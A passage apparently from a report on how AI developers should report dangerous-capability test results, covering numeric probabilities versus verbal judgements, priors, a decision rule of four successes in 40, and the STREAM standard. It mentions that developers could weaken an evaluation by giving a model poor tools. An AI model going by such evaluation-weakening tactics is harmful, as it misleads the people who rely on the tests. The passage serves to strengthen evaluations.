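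The complaint that numbers suggest false precision is harder to answer. The 26% looks like a measurement even though it depends on a prior that nobody measured, and the cost ratio of nine is a judgement. But a reviewer who calls the danger "unlikely" and clears the model has also made assumptions about the prior and the costs that nobody else can check. Numbers let a colleague substitute a different prior and see whether the verdict changes. The page should round its figures and show how much they change under other reasonable assumptions.

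If a quantity is so uncertain that experts can't agree on a range of plausible priors, the developer can leave out the probability and report only the count, the interval and the rule of four successes in 40. Friedman and colleagues found that giving numbers can make forecasters more overconfident, so testers should also record their forecasts and compare them with later results.

A fixed rule may tempt a developer to test half-heartedly, since a model given poor tools will succeed less often. The rule should specify a minimum testing effort that outside testers can check. A test may also reveal a danger that nobody considered when writing the rule. For such cases, STREAM lets developers depart from an interpretation they registered in advance, as long as they acknowledge the change.
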